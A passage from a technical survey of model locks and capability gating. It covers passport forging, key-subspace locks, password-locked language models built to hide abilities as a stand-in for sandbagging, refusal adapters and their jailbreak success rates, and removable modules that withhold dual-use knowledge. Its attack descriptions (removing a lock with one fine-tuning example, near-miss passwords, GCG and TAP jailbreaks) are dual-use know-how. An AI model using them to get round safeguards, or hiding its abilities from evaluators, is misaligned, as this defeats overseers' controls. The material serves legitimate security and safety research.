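LeakyReLU shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. The attacker trains s, t and the added network on a few labelled images. The added network never receives the image, so its output is the same for every query. After training, the attacker can therefore keep the numbers s″ and delete the added network. The added network gives the finished model no new abilities, but it lets a single training step change many scales at once, including moving them across zero.

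| Model and dataset | Real passport | Attacker's images | Scales trained directly | With the added network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.20% | 1,000 | 64.82% | 84.22% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.20% | 5,000 | 83.62% | 88.16% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.05% | 1,000 | 53.91% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.05% | 5,000 | 70.73% | 73.26% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 55.43% | 10% of the training set | 24.93% | 47.85% |

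The attacker does not need the owner's images. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with the other 10,000. The forged scales gave 92.17% accuracy, compared with 93.12% for the real passport. The signs of 91.77% of the forged scales differed from the owner's, so the attacker could also claim the model with a different signature. Chen and colleagues summarise their results as a loss of less than two points with under 10% of the training data. This is somewhat optimistic, since the loss was three points with 4,000 images in this test and 7.6 points on Caltech-256. They compare the attack with training the scales directly, not with training a new network on the same images, but a new network would normally do much worse than the attack's 84% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

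Later schemes derive the signature from a hash of the passport, much as NeuralMark does with its key. *Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack on four schemes in eight settings each. For both schemes without a hash, the forger matched the whole signature in all eight settings. For the two schemes with a hash, including the paper's own, the forger succeeded in four settings for one and three for the other. A hash makes it harder for a forger to claim the model, but it does not stop a thief from running the model with newly trained scales.

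*CHIP* gives each customer a slightly different copy of the model and a matching passport. Using another customer's passport gives less than 21% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This protection depends on a direct connection from the passport to the scales. Without it, one customer's passport gave 92.51% accuracy in another's copy, because the layers in between smoothed out the differences. Training takes 3.4 to 3.7 times as long as for an unprotected model, and queries take 1.3 times as long. The paper simulates a thief without a passport by trying 100 random ones. This test does not cover Chen and colleagues' attack, which trains the scales and shifts without a passport.

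### Keys from a secret subspace

In *SpanKey*, which injects a key into a layer's output h, the owner keeps a secret matrix B with m rows. For each query, the authorised side draws m random numbers α and computes the key k = αᵀB, a random mixture of the rows. Besides the additive form from the first section, h + γk, the paper uses a multiplicative one:

h ⊙ (1 + γ tanh(k))

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and tanh squeezes each entry of the key into the range from −1 to 1.

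Suppose B has the rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). With α = (0.5, 2), the key is (0.5, 2, 0.5, −2). In every valid key, the first and third entries are equal and the second and fourth add up to zero. A later layer can check both conditions with simple sums, so the network can learn to recognise valid keys without memorising any of them.

A random vector is very unlikely to meet such conditions. If keys have d entries and the valid ones form an m-dimensional subspace, then on average a fraction 1 − m/d of a random key's squared length lies outside that subspace. For m = 16 and d = 768, the width of the small GPT-2 model, that fraction is 97.9%.

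### Why correct keys alone are not enough

The obvious way to train such a lock is to inject a valid key with every training image and reward correct answers. The *SpanKey* experiments show that this often fails:

| Dataset and form of injection | No key | Correct key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, additive | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, additive | 84.4% | 84.4% | 31.7% |
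| CIFAR-10, multiplicative | 81.8% | 90.4% | 90.1% |

A valid key contains no information about the image and changes at random during training, so it is noise for the classification task. Training reduces the error by making later layers less sensitive to the key, which the paper calls key absorption.

A short calculation shows the effect. Let M be the lead of the right class's score over a competitor's. For small changes, the key shifts this lead by about γ(u·k), where u lists how sensitive the lead is to each entry of the key. If the entries of a wrong key are independent standard normal numbers, u·k is normal with mean zero and standard deviation |u|. The probability that a wrong key reverses the lead is therefore

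Φ(−M / (γ|u|))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With M = 2 and γ = 0.5, this is 16% when |u| is 4, but only 0.003% when |u| has shrunk to 1.

The formula treats all directions alike, but valid keys vary in only m directions, so training pushes the network to suppress only those. This would explain why wrong keys, which lie mostly in other directions, still did damage in the additive form on CIFAR-10. The additive form is still a poor lock, because the model is just as accurate with no key as with the correct one. In the multiplicative form, tanh bends the valid keys out of their flat subspace, so the noise during training covers many more directions, which may be why wrong keys became harmless too. The paper's own explanation is that multiplication gives the network more ways to weaken the key, since the network can change the size of the values the key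 multiplies.

### Adding a reject class

The remedy is to train on wrong keys as well. The training objective becomes the ordinary error with correct keys plus λ times a penalty for the model's behaviour with wrong keys, with λ = 0.1. The paper compares three penalties on a ResNet-18 with multiplicative injection:

| What the model learns to do with a wrong key | No key | Correct key | Wrong key |
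|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no penalty) | 82.7% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| Give all ten classes equal probability | 47.8% | 79.2% | 64.4% |
| Give the right class a lower score than with the correct key | 77.1% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Choose an eleventh class, "reject" | 0.0% | 90.3% | 0.0% |

Making all ten classes equally likely conflicts with the main task, which requires one high score for the same image, and both aims must share weights. With a reject class, the network only has to detect a wrong key and raise a single score. The training signal for this is strong because, if all eleven outputs start equally likely, a training step pushes the reject score up in proportion to 10/11 and each of the other scores down in proportion to 1/11. The model also learned to refuse inputs with no key, although the penalty covered only wrong keys.

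The zeros in the table may overstate the protection, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Someone with the weights can delete the eleventh output and take the highest of the other ten scores, but the paper does not report how accurate the model would then be. Another of the paper's variants puts the refusal in a separate output. The refusal probability for unauthorised inputs was about 98%, but the ten class scores still gave the right answer for 86.2% of images with wrong keys, so an attacker could ignore the refusal.

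A control experiment drew both "correct" and "wrong" keys at random from the same normal distribution, without a subspace. Accuracy was 89.5% with correct keys and 89.4% with wrong ones, and the model never chose the reject class. This follows from the training objective, because a model that cannot tell the two kinds of key apart does best by giving the reject class a probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, which is never the highest. The control shows only that valid keys must share something the network can learn, and a single fixed key would also meet that condition, so the result does not establish the paper's conclusion that the subspace is necessary.

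The reject class also worked in transformers. With the correct key, GPT-2 was 90.1% accurate on a set of film reviews, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer language model, was 94.5% accurate. Both rejected every input when the key was wrong. A small image transformer reached 75.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with an estimated 80% to 84% for the same short training without a lock.

### Locking a text generator

For GPT-2, the penalty trains the model to give every token in its vocabulary equal probability when the key is absent, because a model that writes text has no set of classes to which a refusal could be added. The paper measures the result by perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

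| Signal strength γ | No key | Correct key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.87 | 13.87 | 13.87 |
| 0.5 | 40,864 | 13.99 | 39,579 |
| 1.0 | 42,263 | 14.77 | 38,358 |
| 2.0 | 42,248 | 17.39 | 20,194 |

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a perplexity of about 40,000 is close to random guessing. At γ = 0.01, the signal is too weak to affect the model, and the three conditions give the same result. At γ = 2, the signal interferes with authorised use, raising perplexity with the correct key to 25% above its level at γ = 0.01. The paper recommends γ = 1, but its results are better at γ = 0.5, where performance with the correct key drops by less than 1% and wrong keys degrade performance slightly more than at γ = 1.

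### Removing the lock with 50 examples

*SpanKey* also tests what an attacker with the weights can do, using a small handwritten-digit classifier. If B leaks, the attacker can unlock the model, because a single random mixture of B's rows gives 99.2% accuracy. If the attacker lacks B and runs the model with no signal, it refuses 99.2% of inputs in one test and 81.7% in another. The paper does not explain the difference.

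Fine-tuning is much more effective. The attacker deletes the reject output, keeps the other ten and trains on a few labelled digits without injecting any signal:

| Labelled digits | Only the last layer trained | Whole model trained | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 64.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 500 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 88.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.9% |

After ten passes through 50 labeled examples, the stolen model does better than a new model trained on 5,000. Training only the last layer works as well as training every layer, so the earlier layers must still produce useful features without the key. Only the last layer turns those features into a refusal, and that layer is easy to retrain. *IDEA* (2024) similarly criticizes other locks for changing the decisions in a model's last layers but leaving the features in its early layers exposed.

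In another attack, the attacker keeps only the first convolutional layer and trains a new classifier on its output. This gave 58.8% accuracy with 50 labels, less than the new model's 64.8%. The paper presents this as evidence that the key signal contaminates early features. However, the attacker's model has only one convolutional layer, which could by itself explain the lower accuracy. A fair comparison would train the same classifier on the first convolutional layer of an unlocked network.

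Recognizing digits is an easy task, and the paper does not repeat the fine-tuning attack on CIFAR-10 or on language models. The number of examples the attack would need in those cases is unknown, but it uses nothing specific to digits.

The signal can also be put in the image. *Authority Backdoor* trains a classifier with correct labels on images that carry a hardware-derived pattern and random wrong labels on all others. A ResNet-18 was 94.13% accurate on CIFAR-10 with the pattern and 6.02% without it, which is worse than guessing because the model was trained to give wrong answers. An attacker who has the weights and labelled images can use gradients to find a pattern that works, and this attack defeated the basic version of the method.

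A stronger version adds random noise to the training images and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each query. The recovered pattern then gave only 9.25% accuracy. This method, randomised smoothing, guarantees that the model's answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level and p is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning class. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. But the owner's pattern has to change the answer, so it must be a larger change than R, and the guarantee does not exclude other patterns of that size. Nor does it cover changes to the weights.

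### Scrambling the state before the output layer

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, places the signal just before the last layer of a language model, where the server can multiply the internal state by a matrix T. T reorders the state's entries, flips some signs and applies three reflections, all of which preserve the state's length. The inverse of T undoes these steps in reverse order.

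Suppose the state is (3, 1) and its entries are the scores of two tokens, so the first token scores higher. Swapping the entries and flipping the sign of the new first one gives (−1, 3), so the second token now scores higher. For an authorised request, the inverse flips the sign back and swaps the entries again, restoring (3, 1). The server derives a new matrix T for every request from a secret, the user's role and a random number, so an attacker cannot learn one fixed matrix by sending queries.

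(The printed formula applies only the inverse to authorised requests, which would scramble a state that nobody had scrambled before. But authorised outputs were identical whichever T the server drew, so the tested system must have applied both matrices or neither.)

The scheme also includes a LoRA adapter. Khan trained it to answer when a key phrase precedes the request and to print a block marker otherwise, a form of password covered in the next section. There are separate keys for general, programming and mathematical requests. These are the shares of prompts for which Llama 3.2 3B gave a useful answer of the right kind:

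| Request | General key | Programming key | Mathematics key |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 96% | 7% | 4% |
| Programming | 5% | 93% | 6% |
| Mathematics | 3% | 8% | 95% |

Khan does not state how many prompts these shares are based on. The quality tests used about 20 items per task, and other tests used six prompts. In one of the six-prompt tests, no authorised answer contained the block marker, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. On school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.7% even with the right key. Khan attributes this to the small sample, and the percentages match a difference of only five problems out of 18. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 20% for Llama and 22% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, while summaries improved.

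Speed fell from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens per second for Llama and from 26.5 to 16.0 for Qwen, a loss of about 40%. Khan attributes this to slow Python code that a faster implementation could replace. But since the scrambling and its inverse cancel for authorised requests, a server could skip both and return the same answers at full speed.

An attacker with the weights can skip them too. The server's code generates T, which is not part of the model file, so standard software would run the same weights without any scrambling. In normal service, the server returns the block marker for an unauthorised request without running the model. Khan acknowledges that the scheme assumes nobody can bypass the server's code, and that anyone with access to the files can copy the adapter.

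The remaining protection is that the adapter refuses to answer when the key phrase is missing. An attacker might get around this in two ways, neither of which Khan tested. The attacker could leave out the adapter and use the public Llama or Qwen model, losing only what the adapter had learned, or could fine-tune the adapter to answer without the phrase.

A developer could move the barrier into the weights by releasing an output layer made for scrambled states, so that standard software would produce nonsense. This would not protect these two models, because Khan's adapter does not change the output layer and the attacker could restore the public version, as with OpenStamp.

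## Locking single abilities with passwords and adapters

Khan's adapter responds to a request only if a key phrase comes before it. Researchers call language models that work this way password-locked because the user types the key into the prompt. A password can protect all of a model's abilities or only one, such as answering medical questions.

### Two behaviours in one set of weights

The idea came from image classifiers. In *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021) put a small pattern of bright pixels on half of the training images and kept their correct labels. The other half had no pattern and wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier was 89.47% accurate with the pattern and 10.20% without it. Ren and colleagues also considered using two separate networks, one good and one bad, with a third to check for the pattern. They rejected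 this design because a thief with the files could keep just the good network, whereas a single network that learns both behaviours has no separate part to cut out.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, applied the same idea to language models. They wanted to know whether safety evaluators could uncover abilities that a model hides, so they needed models with abilities hidden on purpose. Each problem x appears twice in their training data. One copy has the password k before and after it, followed by a strong model's answer. The other copy lacks the password, and a much weaker model's answer follows. Training raises

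log p(y_strong | k, x, k) + log p(y_weak | x)

so the finished weights can produce both answers, and the prompt determines which one comes out. In 80% of the weak copies, the prompt contains a wrong password. Without these examples, the model might learn to respond to any extra text.

### Passwords for customers

Tang, Chuang and colleagues proposed "key prompts" in 2024 to protect commercial models. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025; also ACL 2026) classes them with password locks that control access to paid features, and tests a similar lock for comparison, in which the model refuses when the password is missing. Locking mathematics in Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy on mathematics to zero, as intended, but it also reduced the score for writing SQL database queries from 88% to 1%, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 67% to 6%. DeepSeek-7B-Math kept most of its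 other abilities, but with both mathematics and SQL locked, it still solved 35% of mathematics problems without the password, compared with 40% before locking.

In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) lock a whole model. Their method is meant for a company that fine-tunes a model through another firm's online service and worries that its access credential will leak. In 90% of the training examples, the greeting "Hey! SylphicMind!" precedes the question and the correct answer follows. The other 10% have no greeting and are all answered "Sorry, I don't know", because real answers there would teach the model to answer without the greeting.

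They tested six open models, with 6 to 13 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. These are some of the results on English multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy with greeting | Questions answered without greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.76% | 55.20% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.31% | 66.17% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.74% | 36.25% | 0.00% |
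| GPT-4o mini | 70.00% | 77.00% | 1.00% |

Su and colleagues define the last column as the share of correct answers, but ordinary models score 100% on it, so it must count every question the model does not refuse. Mistral lost accuracy partly because it refused 16% of questions even with the greeting. The lock was weaker in medical conversations, where GPT-4o mini answered 19% of questions without the greeting.

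*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) locks one field of knowledge and leaves the others open. It trains a model on pairs of answers, one detailed and one a refusal. For medical questions, training favours the detailed answer when the key is present and the refusal when it is absent. For other questions, it always favours the detailed answer. The key is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible keys.

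### Near misses

The number of possible keys matters less if wrong keys also work. Su and colleagues tried other words in place of the owner's:

| Owner's word | Word tried | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Vibrant | 100% |
| Vivid | Spark | 33.09% |
| Vivid | Random characters | 3.53% |
| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.81% |
| SylphicMind | AiryIntellect | 0.19% |

The results support their conclusion that invented words are safer than dictionary words, although "EtherealMind" worked almost perfectly. The model probably answers after wrong greetings partly because their refusal examples contain no greeting, so training never penalises it for doing so.

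Training on wrong passwords does not fully solve this problem. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested a lock on dangerous advice, using a training set that included wrong passwords from a pool of 24 words. The test assumed that the service blocks the exact password. Writing the password in capitals or brackets, or using certain wrong passwords, still raised a danger score to between 0.14 and 0.55 above the original model's. Because an attacker needs only one variant that works, an owner has to block or train against many variants of the password.

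### Undoing a password lock with one example

Someone with the weights can remove the lock without finding the password. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with seven billion weights on four tasks, then fine-tuned them on good answers to prompts that lacked the password. One example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability in programming and mathematics, but MMLU took a few hundred. The researchers suggest that MMLU needed more because its answers are single letters, which contain much less information than a worked solution and are easier to memorise.

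When each subject had its own password, fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked the others too, though less consistently on MMLU. An attacker with good answers in only one subject may therefore unlock subjects they know nothing about.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the attacker's examples were poor. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often stayed well below their performance with the password, regardless of the number of examples. On a task of explaining bugs in code, fine-tuning on good reference answers still left a large gap. The hidden ability came from a training method that had produced better explanations than the references, and fine-tuning on the strong model's own explanations closed the gap.

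An attacker with no examples can try reinforcement learning if they can tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, the model attempts 640 problems, and the attacker trains it on the best 64 attempts and repeats. A locked model that solves 10% of the problems produces about 64 correct attempts to train on, while one that solves 0.1% usually produces one or none. This method recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining bugs, but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model. It failed when the locked model produced random tokens. An owner could make the locked model this weak to slow down attackers who have no examples, but one good example may still be enough to open the lock.

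Greenblatt and colleagues also trained very small models, with 18 million weights, to be locked from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning, but the number was still small.

The larger models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later tested two locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B and again found that one correct example of the locked task was enough to unlock it. In one version, the lock covered only a single task, and examples of other tasks did not unlock that model.

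Some locks require no training to remove. The Qwen password locks in *Activation Flow* (2026) are LoRA adapters, and accuracy is 87 to 97 percentage points higher with the password than without it. If the original model already had the ability, anyone with the files can restore that ability by leaving out the adapter.

### A refusal adapter for each unpaid feature

LOCKET, a method by He and colleagues, uses adapters instead of a password. It is designed for a company that runs a model on its own server and sells features separately. The base model has every ability, and for each feature the company trains one adapter that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer logs in, the server looks up what they have bought and attaches the adapters for the features they haven't. A customer who has paid only for mathematics gets the adapters that block SQL, summaries and general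 knowledge. Eight features require eight adapters, whereas training a separate model for every combination of locked features would require 255 models.

Each adapter has to refuse one kind of request, leave other requests alone and withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. Training therefore minimises the sum of two losses. One is the KL divergence from the original model on general conversations, which keeps other answers from changing. The other uses a question x from the locked feature, a fixed refusal c and a useful answer r:

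−log p(c | x, δ) − log(1 − p(r | x, δ))

Here δ is a disturbance added to the model's internal state. For each question, latent adversarial training first searches for the δ of length at most ε that does most to make the model give the useful answer instead of refusing. It then adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses despite this disturbance.

A rough calculation shows why this should help. Let M be the refusal's lead over the useful answer, and let u list how sensitive that lead is to each entry of the internal state. When ε is small, the worst disturbance δ of length ε reduces the lead by ε|u|. If M is 2, |u| is 3 and ε is 1, the model gives the useful answer. To prevent this, training has to raise M above 3 or reduce |u| below 2. A jailbreak also works by changing the internal state, so an adapter that withstands the worst change of a given size should withstand many prompts that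 were not used in training.

### Why several adapters refuse everything

Most customers need several refusal adapters at once, but adding them together makes the model refuse everything. In tests by He and colleagues, the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". Each adapter pushes the model's internal state towards a refusal, and these pushes add up even for requests that none of the adapters should block.

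Suppose the internal state has three entries. The first is 1 for every question, the second is 1 for mathematics and the third is 1 for SQL. Each adapter multiplies the state by a row of numbers, and the result is its push towards refusal. The mathematics adapter has the row (1, 2, 0) and the SQL adapter has (1, 0, 2). Their sum is (2, 2, 2). If the model refuses when the push exceeds 1.5, it now refuses ordinary questions too:

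| Question | Mathematics adapter alone | Both added | Both added and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1.29 |
| Mathematics (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 2.58 |
| SQL (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 2.58 |

LOCKET fixes this by limiting the combined offset's spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any input. In each layer, the limit is τ times the largest norm of any single adapter, where τ is at most 1. If the sum exceeds the limit, the server scales the whole matrix down to the limit. In the example, each row has length √5 = 2.24 and their sum has length √12 = 3.46. With τ = 1, the server multiplies the sum by 0.65, which gives the last column. The model then answers ordinary questions again and still refuses the other two kinds.

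Rescaling shrinks every push by the same factor, so it cannot increase the ratio of the push on a locked question to the push on an ordinary one. With m adapters like these, the push before rescaling is m + 2 for a locked question and m for an ordinary question. The ratio is 2 for two adapters and 1.25 for eight, so eight adapters leave a narrower range of suitable values for τ.

He and colleagues chose τ separately for each combination of features, with values from 0.45 to 0.9. This brings back some of the work that separate adapters were meant to avoid, since eight features have 255 combinations. They also tuned τ on examples from the test sets, which may slightly inflate the results. Eight standard merging methods did much worse. Seven made the model refuse nearly everything, and the eighth left accuracy on the locked features at 29% to 48%. However, He and colleagues used standard settings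 for these methods and did not tune the merging strength for each combination.

### What LOCKET blocks and what it costs

DeepSeek-7B-Math and Llama-3-8B scored zero on every locked feature, whichever combination of the four was locked. Most unlocked abilities stayed close to their original level. The largest loss was in Llama's mathematics, which fell from 28% to 21% when SQL and general knowledge were locked. This is a drop of seven percentage points, or a quarter of the original score, though He and colleagues report it as a loss of at most 7%. MMLU includes mathematics questions, so an adapter that blocks MMLU also blocks some mathematics. On Llama-3-70B, locking the other three features reduced MMLU accuracy from 81% to 75%.

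He and colleagues also locked up to eight features in DeepSeek-7B-Math, using MMLU subjects as the additional features. With seven locked, accuracy on philosophy, the only unlocked feature, fell from 49% to 34%. The model also began to answer some locked questions. It got 10% of law questions right, compared with 35% originally, so if it was as accurate as usual when it answered, it answered about 29% of them. With all eight locked, accuracy was zero on every feature, but because none was left unlocked, that result does not show whether the adapters can distinguish between features.

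To test jailbreaks, they attacked models with one locked feature in four ways. Many-shot prompts contain several solved examples. GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply. In TAP, another language model writes prompts and improves them by trial and error, and AutoDAN-Turbo also builds up a collection of strategies that worked. The table gives the range of success rates over three models and up to four features:

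| Attack | Password lock | LOCKET |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 12% to 92% | 0% to 2% |
| GCG | 25% to 87% | 1% to 3% |
| TAP | 55% to 94% | 2% to 3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 68% to 97% | 3% to 5% |

An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no refusal words such as "sorry", even if the answer was wrong. The difference probably comes mostly from the adversarial training, which the password locks did not have. He and colleagues did not test a password lock with the same training, so the results do not show that removing the password made the model harder to jailbreak.

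They also did not attack models with several adapters. They argue that a prompt that gets past one adapter will also work when others are present. If so, customers with several locked features could get past a lock at least as often as the table suggests, and perhaps more often because rescaling weakens each adapter.

Attaching the adapters takes about a second at login and does not slow down the answers. Each adapter has less than 2% as many weights as the base model.

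### Who holds the base weights

A password stops working as a lock once a customer shares it. If all customers use the same one, the owner cannot tell who leaked it, and changing it means training the model again. Copies that have already left the owner's server will still accept the old password. With LOCKET, customers have no model password to share. They can still share their logins, but the owner can close an account without changing the model.

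*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a different system, also called LOCKET, in which a secret token at the start of the prompt selects an adapter that reveals private data. Without the token, the server uses an adapter that hides the data. A stolen token works until the owner replaces it, which requires retraining only the small network that chooses the adapter. Shaaban and Elmahallawy argue that the model's weights would not help a thief find the token. A thief who also had the adapters could load the revealing one directly, but their threat model excludes attackers with access to the adapters.

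The refusal adapters of He and colleagues give no protection once someone has the base weights, because those weights contain every ability. The attacker can run the model without the adapters and needs no examples, training or password, whereas unlocking a password-locked model without the password takes a little fine-tuning. The company could merge the adapters into the weights before releasing them, but the attacker could then fine-tune the merged model, or use the base model if it is public, as all the tested ones are. He and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can restore locked features, but they exclude this attack because their customers can only send queries. Keeping an adapter on the server protects an ability from someone with the base weights only if the adapter contains the ability, not the refusal.

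## Removable modules that withhold a capability

If a model's knowledge of virology is stored in a separate module, a developer can give that module to a vetted laboratory and leave it out of everyone else's copy. The refusal adapters in the previous section cannot withhold knowledge this way, because their base model already has it.

The simplest way to keep a model from learning an ability is data filtering, which leaves texts on the restricted topic out of the training data. But each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so covering every combination of four restricted topics would take 16 training runs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the cost of training several versions of a leading model as prohibitive. Removable modules are meant to produce the same range of models from one training run.

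### Choosing which weights learn

Training repeatedly calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these updates so that the developer decides which weights learn from which text, although the whole network still makes each prediction.

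The calculation runs backwards through the network, from the error L to each intermediate value v. Gradient routing multiplies each step by a factor α that depends on the training example:

D(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here D(v) is the signal that reaches v, the sum covers every value u computed directly from v, and D(L) = 1. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, no signal passes along that connection.

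Suppose a model's output is a + b, where a = 1 is a core weight and b = 0 is a module weight, and the target output for a virology text is 3. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to a = 2 and b = 1. Deleting the module then leaves an output of 2, so half of what the model learned from the text remains. If training updates only b, it rises to 2, and deleting the module restores the original output of 1.

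Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, treating stories about forests and trees as restricted. When every restricted story was labelled, filtering withstood retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, although it made the model worse at other stories. They attribute gradient routing's advantage to what they call absorption. Labelled stories make the module useful for the topic, so it also helps to predict unlabelled stories, which leaves less error for the core to learn from.

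They then trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons worsened the model's predictions slightly more on general web text than on virology text. After brief training on general text to repair the damage, followed by retraining on two virology examples, the model's loss (the average negative log-probability per token) was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text. The virology knowledge was therefore partly separate from the rest, but retraining on only two examples is a very weak attempt to recover it.

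### A core with small modules

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), Roland and colleagues' method from the first section, handles several topics at once. Their main model has 800 million weights plus four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stands in for specialised code. Each layer has 6,400 hidden units in the core and 640 in each module.

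The label on a batch of training text determines which parts run and which parts learn:

| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one random module | Every part that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core sometimes |

"The core" here includes everything outside the modules, such as the attention heads and the embedding matrix.

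Three settings control the process. Auxiliary spread, the probability that the core learns from a restricted batch, was 0.5 in the main experiment. Core robustness, the probability that a random module is included on general text, was 0.2. The auxiliary factor sets how often training draws on each restricted topic. It was 4 for code and 3 for the other topics, to offset a way of combining training batches that weakened what the modules learned.

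In the main experiment, the general weights learned from about half of the restricted batches, although Anthropic describes them as frozen while the model learns from restricted text. In the toy model, a general weight that learns half as often as the module weight ends up with a third of the correction. The general weights are deliberately trained on some restricted text because this improves the abilities that users are allowed to have.

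After training, the developer can also turn a module partly on by setting its multiplier between 0 (off) and 1 (on). As Roland and colleagues raised one module's multiplier from 0 to 1, the model's performance on that module's topic improved steadily and its general performance stayed the same.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure ability by the loss on text about a topic. Late in training, even a small drop in loss takes a lot of computation, so they convert each loss into training time. The reference is a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. They fit a curve to the baseline's loss after s training steps,

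L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where A, s₀ and α are fitted numbers and α is unrelated to the routing factors above. The curve's inverse, L⁻¹, gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached a given loss. The compute ratio is

CR = L⁻¹(model's loss) / L⁻¹(baseline's final loss)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the finished baseline, and 0.5 means it is as good as the baseline was halfway through training. The ratio should be high for general text and permitted topics, and low for withheld ones.

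Suppose s₀ = 0, α = 0.1 and the baseline finishes with a loss of 2.50 on virology text. With the virology module off, another model has a loss of 2.68. Under this curve, the number of steps is proportional to the loss to the power −10, so

CR = (2.50 / 2.68)¹⁰ = 0.50

The gap looks smaller when expressed as probabilities. A loss of 2.50 corresponds to a typical probability of 8.2% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.68 to 6.9%, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that the model has lost half its knowledge of virology.

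### Results on stories and on restricted topics

Roland and colleagues first trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories that had 48 topic labels, and restricted four of the topics. They compared GRAM with filtering, with LoRA adapters trained on a filtered base, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about restricted text. These are average compute ratios over five configurations, with either no restricted topic or one switched on:

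| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Withheld topics | Withheld, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from other stories. GRAM's results are close to those of filtering in every column. Fine-tuning on 128 passages from each withheld topic undoes almost all of MaxEnt's removal.

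Letting the core learn from restricted stories raises scores on general stories and permitted topics but weakens the withholding. When the core never learned from restricted stories, the ratio for withheld topics was 0.69, while general stories scored 0.90 and permitted topics 0.88. When it always learned from them, these figures rose to 0.89, 0.97 and 1.04. Core robustness works best at moderate values. When it was set to zero, attaching a module reduced the general score from 0.98 to 0.87. When it was set to one, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them.

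The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus 160 million restricted tokens, 40 million per topic. On general text, permitted topics and withheld topics, GRAM and the LoRA adapters again scored about the same as filtering. To test whether the withheld capabilities could be recovered, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each withheld topic, about half a million tokens or 1.3% of the topic's training text. They trained for up to 200 passes over this data and kept the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt.

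GRAM produced all five configurations with the computation of one ordinary training run. Filtering takes five times as much computation for the same five, and would take 16 times as much for all 16 possible configurations. With GRAM, the developer has to store four modules of 49 million weights each, which together add about a quarter to the model's size. A single active module adds about 6%.

### How LoRA adapters compare

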